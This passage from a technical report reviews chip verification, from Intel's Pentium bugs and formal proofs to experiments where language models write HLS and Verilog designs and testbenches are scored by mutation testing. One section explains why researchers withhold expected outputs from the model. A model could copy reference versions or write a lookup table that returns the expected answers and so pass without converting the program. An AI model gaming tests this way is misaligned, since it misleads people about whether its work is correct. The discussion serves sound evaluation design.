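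An internal study sorted the bugs by cause. Careless slips, such as typing errors, made up 12.7% and miscommunication 11.4%. Another 9.3% were faults in the plan of the chip's internal organisation. Corner cases that a designer had implemented incorrectly accounted for only 8%. Changes to the design caused a further 9.3%. Most of these changes were meant to fix an earlier bug or a timing problem, but the designer had overlooked their effect on another part of the design. This is good evidence for repeating the early checks after every repair. In 2.8% of cases, the fault was a wrong or overly strict assertion, which is a check written into the RTL itself.

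The first Pentium 4 chips worked well, and Intel approved the design for production ten months after tape-out, its shortest time for a new processor design of this family. But this record covers only one successful project and comes from Bentley, who ran its checks. His counts stop at tape-out, so we can't use them to calculate what share of bugs the checks missed. His team also filed 350% more bugs than Intel had at the same stage of an earlier processor, the Pentium Pro. That could mean better checking, a design with more errors, or both.

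### Twenty bugs that simulation would probably have missed

Intel could not prove the whole Pentium 4 correct, because the tools of the time could not handle a design that large. It concentrated on the floating-point units, which calculate with fractions and very large numbers, and on the logic that decodes instructions. Bugs in both areas had escaped into earlier chips. Engineers wrote separate specifications for these parts and built up more than 10,000 proofs, which they reran as the RTL changed.

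The proofs found just over 100 bugs, little more than 1% of the total, but the team believed its other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of them. One was in the multiplier. When the chip was set to round results up, certain pairs of numbers produced the wrong value for a bit that helps decide the rounding. Bentley puts the chance of picking such a pair at random at about 1 in 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

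If every cycle Intel simulated had tested a new random multiplication, the chance of finding this fault would have been about one in two billion. Faster machines would not help much. Siemens (2026) advertises FPGA prototypes that ran trillions of cycles of an NVIDIA design in days, but a trillion random multiplications would still have only a one in 500 million chance of exposing the fault.

Ordinary programs could meet the fault far more often than Bentley's figure suggests, because the numbers in real programs are not random. Each of the two numbers that trigger the fault has a run of fourteen zeros next to its lowest 1, and round numbers contain many zeros in binary. A test generator that favoured such patterns would also find the fault sooner, but someone would first have to think of the pattern, whereas a proof covers it even if nobody has.

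Bentley's claim about the 20 bugs is a judgement, since Intel did not run a second project without proofs for comparison. The claim is plausible for the multiplier fault because the arithmetic supports it. Bentley says that this fault and a similar one in the adder could have forced Intel to recall the chip, as an earlier fault had with the original Pentium.

### The Pentium division fault and its cost

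Intel released the original Pentium in 1993 with a faster method of division than its predecessor. The circuit calculates the answer two binary digits at a time, using a table with 2,048 entries to choose each step. Five entries that should have held the value 2 held 0 instead. When a division used one of them, later steps could not correct the error, and the result was slightly wrong. This happened for about one in 9 billion values, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024).

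Intel blamed a script for leaving out the five entries. Shirriff read the pattern of transistors under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. He traced them to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table rather than to the script. If he is right, the circuit matched its definition, so checking one against the other would not have found the bug.

The Pentium's division fault escaped even though Intel had run far more cycles before manufacture than it later simulated for the Pentium 4. Intel's *Pre-Silicon Validation of Pentium*, a set of conference slides, describes an emulator that ran at 300,000 cycles per second. The team used it to run trillions of cycles, start all the major operating systems and try dozens of applications. These runs exposed several other errors, but an operating system can start normally after a slightly inaccurate division, so such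 a run may miss the fault. Comparing every quotient with a correct one would have been more useful for finding this fault than running more software.

Intel found the fault in its own tests in May 1994, when the chip was already on sale, and quietly corrected later chips. In October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed wrong results in his work on prime numbers and told others about them. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After bad publicity and IBM's decision to stop shipping Pentium computers, Intel offered everyone a replacement in December. This cost $475 million, which reflects the number of chips sold and the public anger at Intel's response as well as the error itself.

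Intel has used the case to explain why finding bugs early saves money. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), a talk by an Intel engineer, puts the cost of a bug at about $1,000 during RTL development, $1 million later in the project and $1 billion once the product is on sale. It also cites a 2003 analysis, which estimated that a fault like the Pentium's would by then cost $12 billion because Intel was selling many more chips. The slides give no data for the first three figures, which are rounded to powers of a thousand. The $1 billion figure describes a disaster, and most errors in finished chips cost much less because many have workarounds or affect few customers. A team that used $1 billion as the average cost of a bug that reaches customers would spend far too much on checking.

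Intel set up a research group for formal verification in early 1995. Over the next two years, it proved properties of parts of the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit. In 1997, another floating-point bug was discovered in that chip. The group then verified the complete unit, and from 1999 Intel routinely used formal verification in new designs.

### Proof in place of tests in the Core i7

For the Core i7, Intel made proof the main check for the whole execution cluster, which performs the calculations for more than 2,700 internal instructions. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the work.

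The engineers relied on symbolic simulation, which can feed a circuit variables such as *a* and *b* instead of just zeros and ones, and produces a formula for each output. If the formulas match the specification, the circuit is correct for every value of *a* and *b*. This works well for calculations that pass straight through the circuit. For control logic, where earlier operations affect later ones, the engineers also had to find about 800 conditions that hold when the chip starts and remain true after every clock cycle.

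The team dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list interesting situations and run random inputs until the tests have reached most of them. It still simulated the cluster in the early months, put it through a moderate amount of harder testing, and used simulation as a stopgap where proofs were late. The team also simulated the full chip and used those runs to check the assumptions behind the proofs. Many of the assumptions needed correcting.

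The work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people at a time. Kaivola and colleagues consider that team size similar to, or slightly larger than, a normal testing team for a cluster. Three bugs in the cluster reached silicon, the fewest for any cluster in the chip. Full-chip simulation caught two more that the proofs had missed.

| Error that the proofs missed | Where it came to light | Why the proofs missed it |
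|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal when one unit passed negative infinity directly to another | Silicon | The specification was incomplete |
| Two program threads changed a setting at once, and both received the same value | Silicon | The proof was not finished before tape-out |
| Wrong type of fault reported for some memory operations | Silicon | The cluster followed its protocol, but the protocol was wrong |
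| Warning flag wrongly raised for some very small results | Full-chip simulation | The RTL and the specification had both inherited outdated material |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the result of the next comparison | Full-chip simulation | The proof was not finished |

Kaivola and colleagues conclude that none of the five errors was a failure of the method, since three came from incorrect specifications and two from unfinished work. That is fair as a judgement on the mathematics, but the distinction makes no difference to a customer with a faulty chip. Writing a correct specification and finishing on time are part of using proof in a real project. The fourth error is especially troubling because the specification was supposed to be an independent check on the RTL, but the same mistake had been copied into it. Kaivola and colleagues think that automatically comparing the specifications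 with the model used for simulation would probably have caught at least two of the three specification errors.

The low number of escapes is encouraging, but the comparison with other clusters doesn't show that proof would work equally well on them. The execution cluster is unusually well suited to proof. It mostly does arithmetic, which can be specified briefly and exactly. O'Leary notes that the intended behaviour of other functions exists mainly as English text, tables and diagrams. Intel also had years of earlier proofs to reuse for the execution cluster.

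Kaivola and colleagues also explain why companies had rarely gone this far. If a team adds proof after thorough simulation, simulation gets most of the credit because it has already found most of the bugs. A small amount of proof then finds nothing new, and a large amount finds only a few extreme cases, so proof seems to add little for the effort. A manager who looked only at the number of bugs could get the same impression from the Pentium 4 figures. Combining the two methods does not save much simulation either, because engineers use random tests to find situations that nobody listed, and those tests still have to exercise the parts that the proofs cover.

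### What the 2026 survey measures

Intel's papers are old and describe a very experienced company. Evidence on current projects comes mainly from the survey by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group. In 2026 it had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGA designs.

The 5% of custom-chip respondents who reported first-silicon success amount to 16 people. If the respondents were a random sample of the industry, the true share would probably lie between 3% and 8%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the drop since 2024. A change in who answered the survey is harder to rule out. The earlier figures show a long decline:

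| Survey | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 33% |
| 2020 | 32% |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14% |
| 2026 | 5% |

The 2016 figure comes from Siemens, and those for 2020 and 2022 from Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. The table is not one continuous series, because the way survey participants were recruited changed in 2024. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the surveys up to 2022 recruited people from industry lists, including members of the company's own training site. From 2024, an outside firm supplied participants and screened them for relevant experience. Siemens advises caution in comparing figures from before and after the change. It also reports that many people skipped certain questions in 2024, a problem that was much smaller in 2026.

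On this account, the fall from 14.4% to 5% is a fair comparison because both surveys recruited in the same way. But Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* for 2024 says that year's sample came from several purchased industry lists. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the outside firm used such lists. If the method changed after 2024, it is the latest drop that may come from a different mix of respondents.

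Another weakness of the measure is that the survey would count a planned respin the same way as an unexpected, expensive one. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Such a company may send a design to the factory earlier and use the first chips as a test stage.

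Siemens also sells verification tools, so it gains if chipmakers believe that their present methods are failing. Flaherty's article quotes a Siemens executive calling the 2024 result "astonishing and shocking" and then turns to the company's new tools. The figures may still be accurate, and the 2024 report states that Siemens left its own customer list out of the sample, but outsiders have no comparable survey to check them against.

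I would put some weight on the direction of the trend and very little on the exact size of the fall.

### Why chips need another round

Respondents who reported a respin still named logic and functional errors as a major cause. Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens EDA, says they also reported problems with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Schirrmeister, discussing the 2024 survey, attributed 70% of respins to design errors that followed specification changes. Simulation against an outdated specification would not catch such errors.

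Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that more failures now arise between parts that engineers have checked separately. Each block may be correct, the proofs may pass, and the software may start in emulation, yet the product can fail when everything runs together under real conditions. Different teams may own the parts and may not have written down what each part assumes about the others. In the Core i7 memory fault that reached silicon, for example, the execution cluster did what its agreement with the memory cluster required, but the agreement produced the wrong result.

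This interpretation is reasonable, but the survey cannot establish it. Foster himself says the data do not show that any single factor, such as more processors or new security requirements, lowers first-silicon success. Siemens found at least one embedded processor in 97% of the custom-chip projects, so the survey has few projects without one for comparison.

Other explanations also fit the trend. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster reports that the decline up to 2024 was especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as carmakers and operators of large data centres. Inexperience may be part of the reason. Matt Graham of Cadence, another tool vendor, told Semiconductor Engineering that companies now make four or five times as many chips without a matching increase in staff. Greater design size alone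 is a doubtful explanation, because smaller designs were less likely to succeed first time in the 2014 and 2016 surveys.

Late projects were already common when first-silicon success was higher. *Part 12* (2021) of Siemens' series on 2020 results reports that 68% of custom-chip projects were behind schedule. The share was 66% in 2022, according to *Part 12* of the next series, and 75% in 2024. Schedule pressure may have contributed to the drop in first-silicon success, but the share of late projects hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, when success fell from 32% to 24%.

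FPGAs are an interesting comparison with software because a company can often correct an FPGA design after delivery without making a new chip. Among FPGA respondents, 98% reported that at least one significant bug had escaped into production. They spent about as much of their project time on verification as the makers of custom chips (51% compared with 49%), so the high rate of escapes does not simply come from giving verification a smaller share of the project. The 98% figure does not measure how many bugs escaped or how much harm they did.

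### How verification teams use AI

The 2026 survey was the first in the series to report on AI in verification. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of the 604 participants say they have moved beyond evaluating or piloting AI, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across their verification work. The most common uses are finding the cause of a failure, writing testbenches and tests, and analysing coverage.

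Respondents most often mention higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits. These are their own impressions, and the published summary does not compare escape rates between teams that use AI heavily and those that don't. The main obstacles, which do not include cost, are connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results.

The survey's very broad definition of AI includes optimisation techniques and older forms of machine learning, some of which verification teams may have used for years. We therefore cannot tell from the 82.8% how many teams use a language model to write their tests.

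## Experiments with AI-written hardware: what each stage rejects

The Siemens survey counts teams that use AI, but it does not follow individual designs. In experiments that do, researchers ask a language model for many small designs, put each one through the same stages and record where it fails.

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the HLS ladder in *Evidence-Driven LLM Agent for C-to-Synthesizable-C Conversion and Verification*. They had language models rewrite 107 C programs that run as ordinary software in the restricted C that AMD's Vitis tool accepts. Each rewritten design went through compilation, C simulation, synthesis and co-simulation, and stopped at its first failure. The original C program served as the oracle, and the testbench compared its results with the rewritten design's on automatically generated inputs.

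### Where single attempts failed

The results depended heavily on the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues asked only for a translation into HLS code, four to seven of the 107 designs compiled, depending on the model, and none passed C simulation. A second prompt added brief guidance about HLS and stated the interface the design had to keep. With that prompt and one attempt per program, 24 of the designs written by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini passed all four stages.

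| Stage | Designs that reached it | Designs that passed | Passed, as a share of all 107 | Rejected, as a share of those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 107 | 50 | 46.73% | 53% |
| C simulation | 50 | 36 | 33.64% | 28% |
| Synthesis | 36 | 30 | 28.04% | 17% |
| Co-simulation | 30 | 24 | 22.43% | 20% |

Co-simulation rejected six of the 30 designs that reached it, although the fourth column shows the pass rate falling by less than six percentage points. The last column, not the fourth, is relevant to the cost formula, and it shows that the less resource-intensive stages did not replace co-simulation.

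Thirty designs are a small sample, and on their own they are consistent with a true rejection rate of about 8% to 39%. But the other three models gave similar results, with co-simulation rejecting 18% to 21% of the designs that reached it. All four models worked on the same 107 programs, so their results are not fully independent. Zhao and colleagues do not say what was wrong with the six rejected designs. Some may have been correct but slow, since the system stops any co-simulation that exceeds a time limit.

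The early stages reduced the work. Co-simulation ran on 30 designs instead of 107, although most of that reduction was unavoidable because nobody can simulate a design that does not compile. C simulation removed 14 designs that would otherwise have gone to synthesis.

Errors also become harder to diagnose at each later stage. *ChatHLS* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) lists typical examples. If a program requests memory while it runs, the tool reports that `malloc`, the C function that requests it, is undefined, which identifies the problem. If a loop runs one step past the end of an array, the tool may report only that the testbench failed. The fix is to change `<=` to `<` in one line, but the message does not say which line.

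### How the repair loop works

Zhao and colleagues then let the models repair their designs. With up to three repairs each, 94 of gpt-5-mini's 107 designs passed all four stages, or 87.85%. The loop works as follows:

1. One call to the language model condenses the program and its interface into a short brief, and another writes the first version of the design.
2. Vitis runs the four stages and stops at the first failure.
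3. The system collects the current code, the brief, the name of the failed stage, up to 80 lines of the first error message, and the code within eight lines of any variable named in it.
4. A further call turns this evidence into a diagnosis, which states the kind of failure, the variables involved, the intended repair and what must stay the same.
5. The system searches a store of past repairs. It returns up to three, and only if the stage, the kind of failure and at least one named symbol match exactly.
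6. The model edits the code, a review step checks that the interface is intact, and the new version starts again at compilation.

The model sees only the latest failure. Zhao and colleagues leave out earlier rounds because they believe that a long history leads models astray.

When a design runs but returns wrong values (a mismatch), the system adds three kinds of evidence. Suppose a model rewrites the share circuit from earlier and stores the running total in a 4-bit variable, which holds at most 15. For the inputs 2, 3, 5 and 10, the total should be 20, but it wraps round to 4, so the circuit returns 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 2.5.

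The system first reduces the simulation log to a list of the wrong outputs and the point where they first went wrong. It then works backwards through the code from those outputs. Each share depends on a division, and the division depends on the total, so the suspect lines are the division and the addition that builds up the total. Finally, it adds statements that record values at those lines in both the original program and the rewritten one, and runs both. The original records totals of 2, 5, 10 and 20, while the rewritten version records 2, 5, 10 and 4. They first differ at the fourth addition, which points to the variable that is too small.

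Zhao and colleagues tested this tracing on 50 mismatches whose causes they already knew. The first two steps identified the failed outputs and the first faulty assignment in all 50, and the third found the first point of difference in 45. They did not run the whole loop without the tracing, so its effect on the pass rate is unknown. Removing the store of past repairs reduced the number of designs that passed from 94 to 84. The loop did worst on programs dominated by branching decisions, succeeding on three of eight.

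### Why the model does not see the answers

The system withholds from the model the finished HLS version of each program, stored expected outputs, repairs made by people and the outputs of competing systems. A model that saw this material could copy the finished version or write a table that returns all the expected outputs, and its pass rate would then be a poor measure of its ability to convert programs.

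Zhao and colleagues also argue that such a table would fail synthesis and co-simulation. That is doubtful, because a lookup table is a legal circuit and would pass any test whose inputs it covered. Keeping the answers out of the prompt is therefore the protection that matters. It is incomplete, because traces from the original program reveal some correct values, but the model needs that program as its specification.

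*CorrectHDL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asks GPT-5 to write a circuit in a hardware language, uses a conventional HLS tool to generate a second circuit from the same C program, and compares the two. If their outputs differ, the model receives the test inputs, its own outputs and the expected ones. Across 12 programs with 16 attempts each, an average of 52% of complete designs passed, compared with 13% when the model worked directly from the C code. Showing the model the expected values makes debugging easier, but the same comparison also decides whether the design passes, so a pass is weaker evidence that the circuit would handle new inputs.

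### What the loop adds and what a stronger model adds

Zhao and colleagues ran the loop with four models and compared each result with a single attempt by the same model.

| Model | Passed all four stages in a single attempt | Passed with the loop | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 20.56% | 74.77% | 54.21 |
| gpt-5-mini | 22.43% | 87.85% | 65.42 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 25.23% | 91.59% | 66.36 |
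| DeepSeek v4-pro | 28.04% | 95.33% | 67.29 |

In single attempts, the best model beat the worst by only 7.48 points, while the loop added at least 54 points to every model. With the loop, the gap between best and worst grew to more than 20 points. gpt-4o-mini failed on 27 programs and DeepSeek v4-pro on five. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the loop matters much more than the model, which is right for single attempts but understates the value of a stronger model inside the loop.

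The loop also gives each model up to four tries instead of one, which would produce some of the gain even without feedback. The experiment didn't test retries without feedback, but gpt-5-mini's results allow a rough estimate. Within the loop, 38 of its designs (36%) passed on the first version. Four independent tries at that rate would succeed 83% of the time if all the programs were equally hard, and less often if they were not. The loop reached 88%, so the feedback probably contributed something, though much less than the full 65-point gain.

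A comparison with three earlier systems is less convincing. With gpt-5-mini and the same limit of three repairs, they got between 31 and 37 designs through all four stages. But Zhao and colleagues ran these systems themselves and had to rebuild one from its published description. After three repairs, only 46 to 55 of the earlier systems' designs compiled, about as many as with gpt-5-mini in a single attempt using the better prompt, so the earlier systems were probably not working as intended. On 612 repair cases from the developers of ChatHLS, one of the three, the new system scored 86% for correct function, against the 83% those developers reported for ChatHLS.

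*CHIPCRAFTBRAIN* (Eryilmaz, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It describes a system from the company ChipCraftX that writes Verilog from English descriptions and repairs it up to five times. A small model solved 36.5% of 156 tasks alone and 75.0% inside the system, with no change to the model. Anthropic's much larger Claude models averaged 97.2% inside the same system. Feedback explains only part of the gain, because the system also supplies design examples and hints, many of which came from work on the benchmarks' own problems. Eryilmaz estimates from partial runs that repeated repair added about 15 points.

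These gains were measured on small circuits. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, gpt-5-mini needed an average of 140 seconds per program in total, including repairs. On a benchmark whose circuits are on average 14 times as large as those in the 156 tasks, ChipCraftBrain solved only 15 of 45 tasks, including one of the nine that involved processor components.

### Six languages and a last stage that rejected little

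In *From Natural Language to Silicon*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report findings that seem at first to contradict the co-simulation result. They gave 202 design tasks to three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4, and asked for each circuit in six hardware languages. Designs in languages other than Verilog first had to pass through a translator into Verilog. A simulator then ran each design against the task's testbench. Those that passed went on to FPGA synthesis, including layout, for a small chip on a $10 board.

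The table adds up the three models' results. Each percentage is a share of the designs that reached that stage. The simulation results include up to two repairs, and the FPGA results include one more.

| Language | Attempts | Reached simulation | Passed simulation | Passed FPGA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verilog | 606 | 606 (100%) | 517 (85%) | 448 (87%) |
| VHDL | 606 | 494 (82%) | 374 (76%) | 330 (88%) |
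| Chisel | 606 | 414 (68%) | 322 (78%) | 298 (93%) |
| Bluespec | 606 | 446 (74%) | 322 (72%) | 279 (87%) |
| PyMTL3 | 606 | 367 (61%) | 259 (71%) | 226 (87%) |
| HLS C | 606 | 598 (99%) | 33 (6%) | 33 (100%) |

For individual models, 83% to 100% of the designs that passed simulation also passed FPGA synthesis. Synthesis checks only that the tools can build the circuit from the parts on the chip. It does not run the circuit or check its output, so the high pass rate does not justify skipping co-simulation, the last and most faithful check. The simulation stage in this study is closer to co-simulation because it ran Verilog with a clock, and it rejected 15% to 29% of designs in the first five languages.

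Most of the circuits were also tiny. The typical task needs fewer than 50 lines of code, and the Verilog designs that passed used an average of 24 of the chip's 5,280 logic cells. Most of the benchmarks' reference solutions that failed the last stage were too big for the chip. All 195 reference solutions had passed simulation, but 31% failed on this small chip, compared with 8% on a chip with about 16 times as many logic cells. The AI-written designs did better mainly because they were smaller. Simulation had also already removed many of the designs for harder tasks.

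The published summary gives an overall FPGA pass rate of 86.5% for AI-written designs, but that figure mistakenly includes the 195 reference solutions. The rows for the three models add up to 1,614 passes out of 1,827, or 88.3%. The error is small and does not affect the argument.

### Why HLS C failed in simulation

HLS C is the outlier in the table. The HLS tool, Bambu, translated almost every program, but only 3% to 10% of the resulting circuits passed simulation, depending on the model. The main reason was that the benchmark's testbenches do not follow the procedure that Bambu's circuits use. A testbench for an adder might put two numbers on the inputs and read the sum from an output, but Bambu's circuit waits for a start signal, may fetch its data over a memory bus, and signals when it has finished. The testbench can therefore fail a circuit that adds correctly.

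Many of the 565 failures therefore can't be used to judge whether the logic was right. Some were surely false rejections, but the experiment cannot show how many. The 33 circuits that passed are just as uninformative, because none used more than two logic cells, so they can do little more than a single logic gate. On the larger chip, 15 of the 33 failed, although circuits this small are very unlikely to be too big for it. Fu and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the tools for the two chips handle Bambu's output.

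They acknowledge the mismatch with the testbenches but still conclude that HLS C in its current form is not viable for AI-written hardware. This conclusion holds for their combination of tools and tests, but it is too broad as a judgement on the language, because models did far better in the study by Zhao and colleagues, where the testbenches suited the designs.

Rejection rates also depend heavily on what a stage has to do. For an earlier experiment in *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 32,320 Verilog designs from 32 models. Only 195 (0.6%) passed the first syntax check and then failed synthesis, and 14 of those failures involved a 30-second time limit. Synthesis rejected 17% of the gpt-5-mini HLS designs that reached it. Verilog already describes a circuit, while an HLS tool has to create one from a program and rejects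 a good deal of legal C.

Synthesis was still useful for the Verilog designs because it measured their size and speed. Fu and colleagues scored each working circuit against an expert's version, with 100 for a match. The models' scores were on average 7.5 points below their simulation pass rates, mostly because some working circuits were larger or slower than the expert's.

### How much compilation catches

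According to Eryilmaz, ChipCraftBrain's compile stage catches about 80% of errors before simulation. This is a company's estimate of its own product, with no counts to support it. It is unclear whether "errors" means faulty designs or individual error messages, and one bad file can produce dozens of messages.

In other experiments, compilation caught very different shares of the failures. When gpt-5-mini made single attempts at HLS code, compilation stopped 57 of the 83 failed designs (69%). In the six-language study, Fu and colleagues report that every Verilog design compiled, so compilation caught none of the Verilog failures. One of their models was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ChipCraftBrain also uses, and most of their tasks came from a benchmark that ChipCraftX also used to test its system.

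Even if the 80% is accurate, it describes a saving in time rather than a reduction in escapes, because code that does not compile can never reach manufacture.

### Checking before synthesis

Engineers call moving a check to an earlier point in a project "shift-left". *Shift-Left High-Level Synthesis Verification via Knowledge-Augmented LLM Agent* does this for HLS code by using paired testbenches before synthesis. The paper, which shares several authors with the four-stage study, reports testing the method on 107 pairs of programs.

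gpt-5-mini wrote a usable pair of testbenches for 67% of them when it had three tries at each but no feedback. The other pairs either did not run or fed different inputs to the two programs. The full method measures which parts of the code the tests reach, uses a solver to find inputs that reach the parts they miss, and gives the model up to three rounds of feedback. With this method, the share of usable pairs rose to 94% for gpt-5-mini, and it was 95% for Gemini-3-pro.

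That last figure, which the developers call "dynamic consistency", counts testbench pairs that supplied identical inputs. The developers don't report how many faulty designs the method caught, so its value as a replacement for later checks is unknown. The four-stage study suggests that this value is limited. Its C simulation also compared each design with the original program before synthesis, but co-simulation still rejected a fifth of the designs that reached it.

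Early checks are more clearly valuable when the last step is very slow. In *FPGAgent*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI-written HLS designs through to a physical FPGA board. The final build took three to five hours per design, while the earlier steps took tens of minutes, so they allowed only one build per task. With the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, testing and repairing the C code before the build raised the number of tasks with correct results on the board from 38 to 52 out of 78.

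### From simulation to a physical chip

Wang and colleagues ran their full system with five models, for 390 attempts in all. Of these, 359 passed synthesis, 344 also built and ran on the board, and 314 gave correct results. So 13% of the designs that passed synthesis failed later, and two-thirds of those ran on the board but returned wrong answers.

Some of the wrong answers came from ordinary logic mistakes that the AI-written tests had missed. Others appeared only on the board. Qwen3-Coder-30B produced ten designs that were correct in simulation but wrong in hardware before Wang and colleagues added warnings about known causes to the prompt, and one afterwards. The causes included arrays that behaved differently once the tool had placed them in the chip's memory, and misuse of the directive that makes blocks run in parallel. A few designs never reached the board because they packed so much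 into one clock cycle that the tools could not connect the parts or meet the required speed.

The board results show that simulation lets some wrong designs through, but they do not give a general escape rate. The system also wrote its own board tests, so a design that passed them could still be wrong.

The same uncertainty applies to the 94 designs that passed all four stages in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Co-simulation shows only that the circuit and the original C agree on the inputs tried, although the study describes it as guaranteeing that they are equivalent. Those inputs had also guided the repairs, and a faithful translation of a faulty C program would pass. The published figures would be the same whether two or thirty of the 94 designs were wrong. Finding out would require tests that weren't used in the repairs, or planted faults to check whether the testbenches detect them.

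## Experiments on the checks: how many wrong designs pass

Mutation testing measures how well a testbench detects errors. A tool makes one small change to a correct design, runs the testbench on the altered version (a mutant), and records whether the testbench rejects it. The share of mutants rejected is the testbench's mutation score. Other experiments run two checks on the same AI-written designs and compare which designs each check accepts. Both approaches help estimate how often a check accepts a wrong design.

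### One changed comparison

This Verilog module raises an alarm when a value exceeds a limit:

```verilog
module over_limit (
  input  [7:0] value,
  input  [7:0] limit,
  output       alarm
);
  assign alarm = (value > limit);
endmodule
```

Suppose the testbench sets the limit to 100 and expects the alarm to be off at 50 and on at 150. If a tool inverts the comparison to `value <= limit`, the alarm comes on at 50 and goes off at 150, so the testbench catches the mutant. If the tool writes `value >= limit` instead, the alarm is still off at 50 and on at 150, so the mutant survives. The testbench would need to try a value of exactly 100 to catch it.

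On these two mutants, the testbench scores 50%. A testbench that ran the same inputs but never compared the alarm with an expected value would score 0%, even though it exercised the module's only line of logic.

No testbench can catch a mutant that behaves exactly like the original. For example, `!` and `~` both invert a one-bit signal, so swapping them changes nothing. These equivalent mutants unfairly lower the score and are hard to tell apart from real faults that the testbench missed.

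### Planted faults in a public benchmark

*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied the method to RTLLM v2.0, a public set of 50 design tasks for scoring language models. Each task has a reference design and a testbench. Bhadra's tool first checked that each reference design passed its own testbench, which left 46 designs. It then created 775 mutants by inverting comparisons, resets and outputs, by swapping operators, and by deleting assignments.

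Of the 46 testbenches, 33 (72%) missed more than 5% of their design's mutants, and the other 13 caught them all. The median testbench caught 74.0%, but the pooled figure for all 775 mutants was 56.8%, because designs with more mutants tended to have weaker testbenches. The median was 61.4% in the third of designs with the most mutants and 100% in the third with the fewest.

Three testbenches caught none of their mutants. The first was for an 8-bit adder, and its only mutant inverted the sum, which makes the answer wrong for every input. The second, for a square-wave generator, passed a design whose output was inverted. The third, for an edge detector, missed ten mutants, but all ten had the same kind of fault, so its score is weaker evidence about the testbench as a whole.

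These scores may be slightly too low. Bhadra counted a mutant as missed if its simulation ran out of time, and one testbench fell below the 95% threshold for that reason alone. Some of the surviving mutants may also be equivalent to the original designs.

RTLLM's mutation score is 57%, but the share of wrong AI-written designs it accepts may not be 43%, because many wrong designs fail on almost any input and others contain mistakes that no mutation tool would make. Even so, a testbench that passes an adder with an inverted sum is not checking the sum, so a pass does not show that an AI-written adder adds correctly.

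### How a perfect result fell to 46 out of 60

Bhadra had also built a separate suite of 60 design tasks and required every testbench to catch at least 95% of its mutants. An early version of the work reported that all 60 did, but after two corrections the number fell to 46.

The tool had been skipping 72 mutants in 12 tasks because Bhadra had read the code and judged them equivalent to the originals. When Bhadra ran them, the testbenches caught 36. A testbench can't catch an equivalent mutant, so at least half of those judgements were wrong. Putting the mutants back reduced the number of passing testbenches to 49.

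An outside review then found that the tool was crediting the testbenches with catching mutants that did not compile and faults that only a formal proof had caught. Counting only faults caught in simulation lowered the number to 46. The reviewer also found that if the hidden test files were missing, every mutant failed as a result, so the tool reported a perfect score.

Ten of the testbenches that had been rewritten to reach the threshold had a median score of 77.5% beforehand, and seven of those ten still fall short of 95%. According to Bhadra, part of their apparent improvement came from skipping mutants instead of adding better tests. The rewrites did help in some cases. The score of the testbench for a serial transmitter rose from 52.6% to 93.5% when Bhadra measured both versions in the same way.

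RTLLM's developers did not write their testbenches to meet this threshold, so comparing the two suites favours Bhadra's. A fairer test of either suite would use kinds of mutants that its testbench writers had not seen.

### Simulation and proof on the same designs

In *NotSoTiny*, Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) compared simulation with equivalence checking on designs from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that puts many small circuits on one shared chip. For each of 1,114 tasks, they removed one module from a project and asked a language model to recreate it using only the rest of the project.

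One check was the project's own testbench. For the other, a tool connected the original module and the AI-written one to the same inputs, and a solver looked for any input that would make their outputs differ. For modules with registers, the tool also tried to prove that if the two versions had agreed so far, they would agree at the next clock cycle. It considered sequences of up to 30 cycles, so Ghorab and colleagues warn that it may miss a difference that takes longer to appear.

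For the three models they tested in simulation, 95% to 97% of the designs that compiled also passed the testbench. Far fewer passed the equivalence check. These are the results for the four largest models:

| Model | Compiled | Proven equivalent | Proven, as a share of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 86.8% | 23.4% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 27% |
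| Kimi K2 | 76.6% | 19.0% | 25% |

Among designs that compiled, the gap between the two checks was about 70 percentage points. Much of the gap came from the testbenches. The median project had a single assertion, and its tests exercised about 67% of the code. Simulation with these testbenches rejected only 3% to 5% of designs, so a staged process that included it would have spent time on a check that added almost nothing to compilation.

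The gap can include designs that aren't wrong. The models had no written specification, and a module can differ from the original in ways that don't matter to the rest of the chip. The solver can also fail to prove that two equivalent modules are equivalent. Ghorab and colleagues first compared each original module with itself and kept only the 1,114 of 3,062 tasks where their standard script could confirm the match. But a correct design with a different structure is harder to match than an exact copy, so some false rejections probably remain.

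FormalEval, a 2025 method covered in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, also compares a design with a reference design instead of using test results. It returns either a proof that the two match or an input on which they differ.

### When the reference is wrong

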